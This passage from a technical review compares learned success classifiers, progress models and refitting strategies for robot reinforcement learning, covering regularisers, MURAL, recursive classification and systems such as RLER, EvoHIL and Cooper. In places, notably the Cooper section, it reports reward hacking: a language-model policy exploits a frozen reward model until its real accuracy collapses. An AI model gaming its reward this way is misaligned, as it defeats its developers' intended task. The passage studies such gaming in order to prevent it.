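Suppose an expert always finishes after 50 steps, while the policy knocks the cube off the table after 10, which also ends the episode. With one absorbing state per episode, these states make up 1/51 of the expert's data and 1/11 of the policy's. The best logit for them is log(11/51), or −1.53, so the policy receives about −152 in future reward when it ends the episode. If the policy rarely ends an episode before the time limit, absorbing states are rarer in its data than in the expert's, and it receives a positive reward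 for ending the episode.

When a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, a policy trained with −log(1 − D) and no absorbing states failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned the task quickly. Orsini and colleagues later found absorbing states crucial in environments where episodes vary in length. On tasks where longer episodes were better, −log(1 − D) did much better than other rewards, but this advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added.

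The method needs some adaptation for success classifiers, because photographs of a finished task do not show when an episode should end. The absorbing state also looks the same after a success and after an accident. The discriminator can tell them apart only by the earlier steps, so stopping on detected success still requires an accurate detector.

### Smoothing a steep classifier

When successes and failures are easy to separate, a neural network can keep lowering its loss by sharpening the boundary between them. Several methods limit how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes.

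Strong smoothing can make it harder for a classifier to reject near-misses. Suppose its logit can change by at most 1 for each centimetre the cube moves. If it scores a success 0.99 (a logit of 4.6), it must score a cube 5 cm away at least 0.40, so the policy gets guidance from a distance. But it must also score a cube on the rim, 1 cm away, at least 0.97. To score that cube below 0.5, it would have to lower its score for successes, for example to 0.62, with the rim at 0.38. A reward threshold of 0.85 would then reject both.

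**Mixup**, the blending of training images described earlier, follows the formulas

s̃ = λ · s₁ + (1 − λ) · s₂ and ỹ = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂.

Singh and colleagues drew λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution with α = 1, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In simulation, mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it at pushing a mug. Mixup is easy to add to existing code, but many of the blended images show scenes that could not exist.

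**A gradient penalty** adds a term to the classifier's loss:

λ_gp · E[(‖∇f(s)‖ − k)²],

where ∇f(s) measures how sharply the output f changes with the input, k is the preferred steepness and λ_gp sets the strength of the penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues used one because a discriminator trained on a replay buffer overfits easily. Orsini and colleagues found that k = 1 was slightly better on most tasks, but k = 0 was much better at hammering a nail from human demonstrations. Calculating the extra gradient makes each update slower.

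**Spectral normalisation** divides each weight matrix W by its largest singular value, the most that W can stretch any input:

W_norm = W / σ_max(W).

If a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by up to a factor of 4, dividing its weights by 4 lowers that limit to 1. With common activation functions, scaling every layer this way also limits the steepness of the whole network. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that this scaling appeared to make training more stable when applied to the discriminator, but made no noticeable difference when applied to the network that predicts future reward. The paper did not test either observation rigorously.

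**An information bottleneck** limits how much the discriminator can use from each observation. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018), an encoder turns each observation into a noisy code z, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training adds a penalty,

β · (E[KL(e(z|s) ‖ p(z))] − I_max),

where e(z|s) is the distribution of codes for observation s, p(z) is a fixed reference distribution and I_max is the information limit. If the codes carry too much information, β rises and the encoder has to discard detail. The method learned movements such as running, including from raw video, and substantially outperformed earlier adversarial imitation methods. For a success classifier, the danger is that the discarded detail may include the small gap between a seated part and one that sits slightly too high.

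### Comparing the regularisers

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argued that imitation from a replay buffer works well only if the learned reward changes gradually between nearby states. A year later, Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on their four easiest tasks without an explicit regulariser. The findings may be compatible, since a network can be smooth without an explicit regulariser.

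On their harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid or a five-fingered hand, regularisation did help. Spectral normalisation was the best of seven methods overall. Gradient penalties came close behind, as did two standard machine-learning techniques: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks its weights. Mixup ranked below these. The researchers varied the other settings along with the regulariser, so the ranking does not depend on one choice of learning rate or algorithm.

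The best regulariser may still depend on the kind of data. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, the positive-unlabelled loss from Xu and Denil worked best. Discriminators trained on human demonstrations also needed to be smaller and more strongly regularised than those trained on demonstrations from a trained policy, probably because human habits are easier to overfit. Two tasks are too few for a general rule, but the results may be relevant to robot success classifiers because their success examples usually come from people too.

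A later test by Chirra and colleagues found a very different ranking. They combined five regularisation settings with GAIL's reward formula and with the bounded formula that their language model had discovered. The table gives average scores over three simplified video games, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert:

| Regularisation | GAIL's formula | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
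| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Bonus for uncertain outputs | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalisation, the best method in the 2021 study, was by far the worst with GAIL's formula and no better than using no regulariser with the discovered one. Chirra and colleagues took the regularisers' settings from that earlier study, so retuning them for the games might narrow the gap. These results are also averages, and performance varied widely between games. Even so, they suggest that success on other tasks is not enough reason to adopt a regulariser. A robot team should compare at least one regularised classifier with an unregularised one, training with its own reward formula and judging by the true success rate.

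### Rewarding unfamiliar states

Smoothing can also point the policy in the wrong direction. In a maze, a smooth classifier may give high scores to positions just across a wall from the goal, although the route from there is long. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *MURAL* that VICE got stuck in such places. They argue that a classifier's scores should reflect uncertainty about states the policy has rarely visited, instead of being near zero.

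Their method uses conditional normalised maximum likelihood. To score a state s, the program:

1. adds s to the training data as a success, trains a classifier, and records the probability p₁ that it gives to "success" at s;
2. adds s as a failure instead, trains another classifier, and records the probability p₀ that it gives to "failure" at s;
3. uses p₁/(p₁ + p₀) as the reward.

If s is unlike anything in the data, both classifiers can easily fit its added label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If s closely resembles many known failures, the first classifier cannot classify s as a success without misclassifying those failures, so the reward is low.

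The calculation is exact if the classifier treats every state separately. Suppose s appears G times among the positives and N times among the negatives. After adding a success, p₁ is (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). After adding a failure, p₀ is (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The reward is therefore

(G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

Here are some values for the tray task:

| State | G | N | Ordinary classifier | MURAL's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
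| Never seen | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Failure, seen 8 times | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Failure, seen 98 times | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Success that the policy has not reached | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Success that the policy often reaches | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The first three rows show how the rule encourages exploration. A new state earns a moderate reward, which shrinks as the policy returns to it. The last row shows that the rule does not fix mislabelled successes. A success that has become common among the negatives earns 0.21, less than a state the policy has never visited.

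A neural network also generalises between states, so an unfamiliar state that resembles the success examples scores higher than one that does not, which makes exploration more directed. In one maze, the policy had visited only about 70% of the positions by the end of training. The policy performed poorly when its reward came from an ordinary classifier plus a novelty bonus computed the same way but without the success examples.

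Training two classifiers for each state takes 15 to 21 seconds, which is far too slow. MURAL uses meta-learning to find starting weights from which a single training step approximates the full result, cutting the time to about 0.009 seconds per state. A round of 1,000 robot steps took 39 to 74 seconds in total, up to twice as long as with an ordinary classifier. Full retraining would have taken at least four hours.

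Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a walking robot and a robotic hand. Each had 150 success examples and five training runs. MURAL learned faster than VICE, often reached a higher success rate than most other methods, and did better than VICE combined with a bonus for visiting new states. However, these classifiers received positions and joint angles, and Li and colleagues left real-world tests for future work. With camera images, a change in lighting could make a familiar failure look new and raise its reward. A real robot may also need limits on where it explores, since the rule initially rewards any unfamiliar outcome, including accidents.

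### Balancing the two learners

The classifier's learning rate can matter as much as its regulariser. Without regularisation, Orsini and colleagues got the best results with a discriminator learning rate of 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for training the policy. They suspect that learning this slowly acts as a form of regularisation. The learning rate mattered much less with methods that constrain the network directly, such as spectral normalisation.

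A classifier's learning rate and its number of updates are separate settings. Most of the study's runs used one discriminator batch for each batch of policy training. Doubling the number of discriminator batches slightly improved results on the robotic-hand tasks. Singh and colleagues updated their classifier far less often, ten times per 1,000 robot steps, but used a learning rate of 0.0003. Combining one system's update ratio with another's learning rate could therefore produce a classifier that hardly changes or one that overfits.

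A policy that already has some skill can lose some of it when joint training begins. Orsini and colleagues first trained policies to copy demonstrations, but the policies' performance usually fell quickly once adversarial training began, because the discriminator and critic were still untrained. In most environments, copying demonstrations first improved the final performance very little. In the language-model experiments with persistent negatives, the discriminator's training began during the student's initial training on teacher answers. A robot team could similarly train the classifier and critic on the starting policy's attempts before using either to update the policy.

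Normalising the reward can remove some of the drift caused by a changing classifier. The language-model experiments generated eight answers to each prompt and converted their rewards to

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the earlier tray example, the logits for a clear success and an ambiguous image were 4.50 and 0.92 early in training, and 0.81 and −1.10 later. If a group contains two attempts of each kind, the normalised rewards are practically the same at both stages, because only the relative differences within the group count.

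This works only if the attempts are comparable, which for a robot means starting from similar scenes. It also can't correct a wrong ranking. If the attempts are equally good and their scores differ only because of classifier noise, dividing by the small standard deviation turns that noise into a large learning signal.

Limiting the size of the reward is simpler, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Chirra and colleagues think their discovered formula is stable partly because its values stay between 0 and 1, but two other formulas with the same range did worse. Orsini and colleagues found that clipping extreme rewards helped a formula with an exponential term, gave small gains with −log(1 − D) and made no difference to the others. Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than changing the reward formula or the learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

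### Predicting future success directly

Another approach removes the separate reward model. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) train one classifier, C(s, a), to predict whether an action will lead to success later. This classifier replaces the critic, so no critic has to be updated to match a separately trained reward. They call the method recursive classification of examples because the classifier's predictions for the next state help train it on the current state.

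The program converts the classifier's output into odds, w = C/(1 − C), which estimate the probability of future success, with more weight on the near future. It then trains on two kinds of data:

- **Success examples** get the label 1 and the weight 1 − γ. The current policy supplies the missing actions.
- **The policy's own steps** get the label γw/(1 + γw) and the weight 1 + γw, where w is the odds at the next state.

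Suppose γ is 0.99 and the classifier outputs 0.375 for the next state, so w is 0.6. The current step then gets the label 0.373. VICE would label it 0, however close the robot was to finishing. With this method, a step gets the label 0 only if the classifier predicts no later success. The policy is trained to choose the actions with the highest C.

In theory, the best classifier satisfies

w(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · E[w(s′, a′)].

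The first term acts as the reward, although the program never calculates it. Success examples alone do not determine this term, because it also depends on how often the user visited the same states without succeeding. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the replay buffer. This makes p(success | s) proportional to p₊(s)/p_buffer(s), another density ratio, so the implied reward for a success still falls as successes fill the buffer, even though the method has no reward model. The method is proven to converge only when the data is fixed and every state and action has a separate value.

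With 200 success examples per task, the method nevertheless beat VICE, Discriminator-Actor-Critic and several other approaches on all seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer a nail, tasks on which the other methods made no progress. It also did best on three tasks with camera images, and was the only method to make progress at clearing an object off a table.

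All the methods struggled with harder image tasks, including image versions of the seven manipulation tasks. Recursive classification also failed when it received full demonstrations instead of success examples. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated even when the policy worked well. Because C predicts future success, a high value does not mean the task is finished. A robot that has to stop when the cube is in the tray would still need a separate success detector.

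## Success and progress models that are refitted as the policy learns

Eysenbach and colleagues' classifier predicts whether the current policy will succeed later, so the correct output for a state changes whenever the policy changes. The correct output of an ordinary success classifier doesn't depend on the policy, because whether a red cube is in the tray doesn't depend on the robot's skill. Progress models can be of either kind, depending on what they learn to predict. Refitting a model on the policy's new attempts can keep its predictions up to date, but errors in the new labels can then change the reward.

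### What a progress model predicts

The table gives illustrative targets for the same image, of the gripper holding the red cube above the tray, early in training and after the policy has become faster and more reliable.

| Target | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task done now? | 0 | 0 |
| Share of a demonstration's time that has passed | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability that the attempt will succeed | 0.3 | 0.9 |
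| Expected number of steps left | 60 | 20 |

Elapsed time is the easiest target to obtain, because a program can compute it from any demonstration. In a video of 100 frames, frame 70 gets the label 0.7. But the label depends on the demonstrator's pace. If one person grasps the cube 80% of the way through a video and another does so at 30%, a model trained on both will give the grasp a value of about 0.55.

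Elapsed time measures progress even less accurately in a policy's own attempts. A policy may stall for fifty steps, drop the cube or try the same grasp three times. Time keeps passing while progress stops or goes back to the start. Demonstrations rarely show such problems, so a model can fit them by learning how a video usually unfolds. In their survey, Liang and colleagues found that dense scores follow the course of an execution more than the state of the task.

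*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models by playing demonstrations forwards and backwards and measuring whether each model's score rose and fell accordingly. A result of 1 is perfect, and a negative result means that the score moved the wrong way. On one simulated benchmark, TOPReward, which prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress, got 0.79 forwards and −0.81 backwards, so its score rose about as steadily when the robot was undoing the task. Robometer, fine-tuned on the same benchmark, got 0.77 and 0.15.

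RECAP, the method the company Physical Intelligence used to train its π*0.6 robot policy in 2025, uses a value function that predicts the time remaining in an attempt. Each step subtracts one point and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, so a state has a lower value when more steps remain or failure is more likely. RECAP uses changes in this value to label which actions turned out better than expected, and the policy receives these labels as an extra input during training. Stalls and retries use up steps, so the prediction target accounts for them. The target also changes as the policy gets faster, so each round refits the value function on the enlarged set of attempts, starting again from the pretrained weights to limit drift.

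The probability of eventual success also depends on the policy, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* for language models that solve problems step by step. If an early robot policy often drops cubes that it holds by a corner, a model trained on its attempts might give corner grasps a value of 0.2. A later policy may place such cubes reliably, but a frozen model would still penalise the grasp. Old values remain useful for a while, since actions that raise the old policy's chance of success usually improve on that policy. The values become less useful as the new policy diverges from the old one.

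### Lowering the progress of the policy's own states

One way to refit a progress model needs no outcome labels at all. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, trained a model on demonstrations to predict elapsed time from three images: the start, the present and the goal. The model outputs a normal distribution with mean μ, and the reward is

r = μ − 0.4 · H,

where H is the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread. The policy therefore earns less in states where the model is uncertain.

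A random early policy produces images unlike any demonstration, and the model may overestimate their progress. During reinforcement learning, the program therefore alternates between two updates to the model. One repeats the original training on demonstrations. The other, called push-back, trains the model on recent images from the policy with a target of 0.9μ, where μ is the model's current estimate.

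For images that never appear in the demonstrations, these reductions accumulate. If the model reaches its target each time, the estimate falls by half after about seven updates. For images that appear in both sources, the demonstrations pull the estimate back up. Suppose the demonstrations give a state the value δ, and the state is v times as common in the policy's data. If both updates have equal weight and their target distributions have equal spread, the estimate settles at

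μ = δ / (1 + 0.1v).

A finished task with δ = 1 then gets a reward of 0.91 when it is equally common in both sources, and 0.50 when it is ten times as common in the policy's data. VICE's formula would give 0.50 and 0.09 in these two cases. Push-back lowers the reward for success less than VICE does, but the reward still falls as the policy succeeds more often.

The experiments fit this account. Across six simulated manipulation tasks, with five runs each, push-back helped most on hard tasks such as opening a door and hammering a nail. On the easy task of reaching a point, the policy's performance peaked after a tenth of the training steps and then declined more than it did without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the method had started to penalise good behaviour. An outcome label would let the program apply push-back only to failures.

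### What potential-based shaping protects

Another way to limit the damage from a poor progress model is to reward changes in its output. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to a task's reward does not change which policy is best. Here Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state, including a learned estimate of progress. AIRL's correction term, described earlier, has the same form. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate values cancel:

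Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting value does not depend on the policy, and the final term disappears if the program sets the potential to zero after the episode ends. Shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start.

If a model wrongly gives a cube on the rim a progress value of 0.9 and that value is used directly as the reward, the policy receives 0.9 at every step, or 18 if the cube stays there for 20 steps. If the value is used as a potential with γ = 1, the policy receives 0.9 once, when the cube arrives, and loses 0.9 when the cube leaves or the episode ends. The policy may waste time exploring the rim, but it gains no total reward by stopping there, so a wrong potential can slow learning without changing the goal.

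Shaping preserves the best policy only for the reward it is added to. If that reward comes from a success classifier that accepts cubes on the rim, shaping preserves the classifier's mistake. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses a learned progress model as a potential, refits it online and states that the best policy stays the same. But its reward consists of the shaping term alone, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The best policy is the one that maximises the model's last progress estimate, errors included, or, if the final potential isn't counted, every policy is equally good.

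A changing potential causes no difficulty if the program scores a whole episode with one version of the model, but mixing versions causes problems. For example, a refit might lower the potential of a cube on the rim from 0.9 to 0.2, while a cube on the table stays at 0. The replay buffer would still contain steps onto the rim with a reward of +0.9 from the old model, alongside new steps off the rim with a reward of -0.2. A critic trained on both would learn that moving the cube on and off the rim gives a net reward of 0.7 each time. Rescoring every stored step with the latest model removes this false gain, though the critic still needs time to adjust.

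Differences between successive predictions can also be too noisy to guide individual actions. Gao and colleagues tested this on 2,500 possible next words in partly written solutions to mathematics problems. The value of the partial solution had some power to predict whether the finished answer would be correct (AUROC 0.64), but the change in value from adding one word had almost none (correlation 0.02).

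### Refitting on the outcomes of attempts

Wu and colleagues' reward model, eVTA, predicts the probability that an attempt will succeed. It requires the final outcome of each attempt, but no demonstrations or labels for intermediate steps. Its inputs are the instruction and five recent observations from two cameras. At the last step, the model's target is the outcome, 1 or 0. At every earlier step, the target is the prediction for the next step, made by a slowly updated copy of the model, so the outcome gradually influences predictions for earlier steps.

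A simpler alternative is to label every frame of a successful attempt 1 and every frame of a failure 0. Both methods have the same correct answer on average, but the simple labels are noisier, because a good grasp gets a 0 whenever the robot later drops the object. The step-by-step targets scored 0.84 on forward demonstrations and 0.77 on reversed ones, while the simple labels scored 0.37 on both. The simple labels predicted final outcomes slightly better, with a squared error of 0.04 instead of 0.06.

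Wu and colleagues also give some failed attempts a target above 0 if their video features lie close to those of successes, because the robot may only have run out of time. This seems risky because a cube left on the rim also looks close to a success, and the rule could give partial credit to the near-misses that are most important for a reward model to reject. They did not test the rule on such cases.

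The reward for a step is the predicted probability minus 1, which removes the incentive to prolong an attempt. In simulation, a fixed eVTA raised success by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on four groups of tasks. It had trained on 1,600 attempts by a different policy, so a reward model does not always need the current policy's data to be useful. On the longest tasks, it raised success by 10.8 points, while rewarding only the final outcome lowered success by 1.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

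RLER (reinforcement learning with evolving rewards) adds the refitting. It ran on a real robot arm with two tasks: moving a carrot from a conveyor belt to a plate, and placing one shuttlecock on another. The starting policy made 50 attempts, eVTA trained on their outcomes, and the policy then trained on the recorded attempts. The improved policy made another 50 attempts, and both models trained again. For comparison, a "fixed" eVTA trained once on the same kind of data: 50 attempts from the starting policy and 50 from the improved one. The starting policy then trained once with this model's rewards. The total amount of training was the same in both cases.

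| Policy | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32/50 | 30/50 |
| RLER, after round 1 | 35/50 | 38/50 |
| RLER, after round 2 | 42/50 | 43/50 |
| Fixed reward model, all 100 attempts | 36/50 | 39/50 |

Across both tasks, RLER succeeded in 85% of trials and the fixed version in 75%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points and doesn't account for variation between training runs. Most of the gap comes from unfamiliar conditions, such as a carrot placed farther away, where RLER succeeded in 33 of 45 trials and the fixed version in 25. Under familiar conditions, RLER succeeded in 52 of 55 trials and the fixed version in 50.

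Even if the gap is real, refitting may not have caused it. Both final reward models had trained on attempts from both policies, so neither was out of date in the usual sense. The policies differed more than the reward models did, because only RLER's policy trained in two stages. A better control would train the policy in two stages while keeping the reward model from round 1. The policy also learned from recordings, so it could not find and repeat new errors in the reward during a round.

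Wu and colleagues also ask whether a separate reward model is necessary. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, an ordinary critic predicts the same probability of success as eVTA. In a simulated comparison over 1,280 attempts, a policy with such a critic got worse, while one rewarded by eVTA improved steadily. But eVTA had already been trained on 1,600 labelled attempts, so the result does not show that a separate model would do better with equal data.

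### Adapting to a change in appearance

A classifier can go out of date even if the policy stays the same, for example when someone moves a lamp. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, built on the HIL-SERL recipe, in which a person supervises the robot and can take over. Their system uses the person's success confirmations to update the classifier during training:

1. When the person confirms a success, the resulting image becomes a positive. Every other image becomes a provisional negative, even if the classifier accepted it.
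2. The program trains a candidate classifier with five negatives for every positive. A penalty keeps its logits close to those of the original classifier.
3. It tests the candidate on a quarter of the data that it held back. The candidate must exceed 92% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on positives and negatives.
4. If the candidate passes, every weight in the working classifier moves a tenth of the way towards the candidate's.

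The robot receives a reward of 1 when the person confirms success or when the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 for two images in a row. Stored rewards do not change after an update, which keeps the critic's training data stable but preserves any earlier mistakes. Zhang and colleagues added no shaping term because they wanted to keep the original goal of finishing the task.

Step 1 keeps the classifier from reinforcing its own errors, because a false positive may earn a reward but can never become a positive training example. But the same rule brings back mislabelled successes. If the classifier detects a success before the person presses the button, the episode ends and the image is added to the negatives. With equal total weight on the two classes, the optimal score for a success falls below the 0.95 threshold once such images make up more than about 5% of the negatives.

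Ending the episode at the first detected success helps keep the share of unconfirmed success images low. One or two such images hardly matter in an attempt of several hundred steps, but two would make up 8% of a 2.5-second insertion at ten steps per second. The risk is therefore greatest for short tasks, and it grows if people confirm fewer successes as they come to trust the classifier.

The two tasks were pushing a piece of candy and stowing a medicine box, and the researchers changed the scene twice during training on each. They measured each classifier's balanced accuracy against the person's confirmations. By the end, the updated classifier reached about 96% on the first task and 91% on the second, while the original had dropped to 46% and 40%. After one scene change on the stowing task, the updated classifier fell to about 65% before it recovered.

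This test favours the updated classifier. The test images came from the same growing collection that supplied its training data, and an unconfirmed success counted as a failure for both classifiers. The policies' success rates are better evidence. With altered lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of attempts at pushing and 73% at stowing, compared with 70% and 47% when the classifier did not adapt. Each figure comes from one selected policy from one training run, but gaps of 23 and 26 points are large enough to suggest that adapting the classifier helps.

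On these two tasks, HIL-SERL reached only 20% and 15% in the altered lighting. Its larger gaps from EvoHIL are weaker evidence about the classifier, because EvoHIL also changed how the policy produces movements and trained it on artificially relit recordings, which HIL-SERL did not receive.

### Refitting on rule-checked answers

In mathematics, a program can label a language model's answers by comparing them with known solutions, a source of labels that most robots lack. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such a program to update a reward model at every training step. The program rejects many correct answers because of their format. In a test on labelled answers, it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct ones, but it also accepted only 15 incorrect ones, so the answers it accepts make good positive examples.

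For each question, the policy writes 16 answers. The reward model compares them with the reference solution, and its scores are the policy's rewards. To update the reward model, the system picks one answer that the rule accepts and uses it as the positive. A second language model alters this answer so that it reaches a wrong result, and the rule checks that the result is wrong. The system uses the same loss as in the experiments with persistent negatives, but the correct answer replaces the teacher's and the altered answer replaces the student's. If the system cannot make a valid pair, it skips the update for that question.

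The table gives scores for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 74.1% | 54.6% |
| Frozen reward model | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Rule alone | 76.4% | 57.6% |
| Cooper | 77.0% | 58.1% |

With the frozen reward model, the policy's accuracy collapsed after about 120 training steps while the reward rose almost to its maximum. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model, although the model had been right on 89.4% of a separate set of test answers. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept improving. The updated reward model's accuracy on the test set stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7%. This suggests that the updates fixed errors that the policy could exploit but that the test set does not cover.

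Cooper's advantage over the rule alone is much smaller. Averaged over five sets of problems, Cooper scored 58.0% against the rule's 57.5% with one language model, and 42.7% against 42.2% with a second. The frozen reward model also received no help from the rule during policy training. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from access to a reliable rule, and a frozen model combined with the rule might have done nearly as well. Hong and colleagues did not run this comparison.

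A more direct test by Gao and colleagues shows that refitting can fail even with reliable labels. Their reward model, IPVRM, estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. They trained a policy with a frozen version of the model and with versions updated on the policy's latest rule-checked answers. With plain updates, the reward model's accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with the frozen model.

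The labels in this failure were mostly right but badly balanced. When a question is easy for the policy, nearly all its answers are correct, and the model can lower its loss by predicting success for everything. Two corrections address this:

- **Weights.** If a share μ of the answers to a question is correct, each correct answer gets the weight 1 − μ and each wrong one μ. With seven correct answers out of eight, the weights are 0.125 and 0.875, so both groups have the same total weight.
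- **A shifted baseline.** Before calculating the loss, the program adds the log-odds of μ to the model's score. The model then has to learn only how an answer differs from the usual result for that question.

Either correction made the updates stable and better than freezing the reward model, and using both worked best. For a second policy, the two together raised average accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%. The policy's reward also included the rule's result directly, so these experiments do not show how the policy would do with the reward model alone. As a robot's policy improved, its success data would become unbalanced in the same way.

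### The case for freezing

A frozen model gives the policy a fixed goal, so the critic never has to unlearn old rewards, and a rising reward curve means the same thing throughout a run. Engineers can also test the model thoroughly before training starts. That test may miss failures that only a later policy produces, but its results still apply to the model in use. A refitted model needs a new test after every update, which is easy when the policy answers mathematics questions but laborious when it controls a robot.

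Freezing the classifier also keeps the policy's behaviour from affecting the labels. In PAKT, people labelled all the examples before training, so the policy's behaviour could not cause the classifier to reject real successes. That problem occurs with VICE and can occur with EvoHIL.

*VLAW* trains its success judge on the policy's own attempts, but only once, in the first of two rounds. The policy first attempted five groups of household and drawing tasks on a real robot, 50 times per group, and people labelled the outcomes. The judge, a vision-language model, trained on these labels. In both rounds, a video model generated 500 imagined attempts per group, and the policy trained on those the judge accepted, along with the real successes.

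On 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge's direct yes-or-no answers accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures. The researchers therefore used the stricter 0.8 threshold described earlier. The policy copies accepted attempts, so it would imitate any accepted failure. Rejecting a success wastes only some computing time, because the video model can always generate more attempts.

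A fixed judge can become safer to use in this role as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures for it to accept. If the imagined attempts had the starting policy's success rate of 46%, successes would make up 57% of the attempts accepted using the direct answers. At the first round's final success rate of 74%, the same error rates would raise that share to 82%. Coverage shift reduces this gain if the remaining failures are harder to recognise.

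The policy's success rate rose from 46.0% to 74.4% after one round and 86.8% after two. Training only on real successes gave 64.8% and 75.2%. The judge was still useful in the second round without refitting, but the experiment did not include a refitted judge. Two rounds of imitation also give a policy far fewer chances to find the judge's errors than thousands of rounds of trial and error.

### When to refit

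**The source of the labels** matters most. People, rules and sensors can correct a reward model because their errors are largely independent of the model's. A model that labelled its own training data would reinforce its mistakes. Push-back and VICE avoid this by giving all of the policy's states the same label, but this penalises successful states too. If nobody can check the new attempts, a carefully tested frozen model is probably the better choice.

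A frozen model keeps rewarding a false positive for the whole run, and training can make that error more common. When a model is refitted, a wrong label can change its scores for many similar states, including ones it previously judged correctly. EvoHIL's acceptance test and gradual updates limit the damage from wrong labels, but they also delay the correction of real faults.

**The longer a policy trains**, the more likely it is to find a false positive. If it reaches a particular false positive by chance once in 1,000 attempts, it has an 18% chance of finding it in 200 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. A frozen classifier is therefore easier to justify for an hour of practice on one assembly task than for weeks of training or for a robot that moves between buildings. Cooper's frozen model failed only after the policy had written at least 60,000 answers.

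Direct comparisons between freezing and refitting are still scarce, and most changed something else as well:

| System | Source of new labels | Reward model updates | What clouds the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLER | Outcome of each attempt | After each of two rounds | Only RLER's policy trained in two stages |
| EvoHIL | A person's confirmations | Repeatedly, if a test allows it | One training run; the agreement test reuses training data |
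| Cooper | A rule and altered answers | At every step | The frozen model had no help from the rule |
| IPVRM | A rule | Repeatedly during training | The policy also received the rule's verdict |
| VLAW | People | In the first round only | No version refitted in the second round |
| PAKT | None during training | Never | No refitted version |

EvoHIL gives the best evidence for refitting after a visible change in the scene, and IPVRM most clearly shows the risk of refitting carelessly. Neither isolates the benefit of refitting when the policy improves but the scene stays the same. That would require several training runs comparing two policies. Both would practise in the same stages, and people would label the same number of attempts for each, but only one policy's reward model would learn from the new labels.
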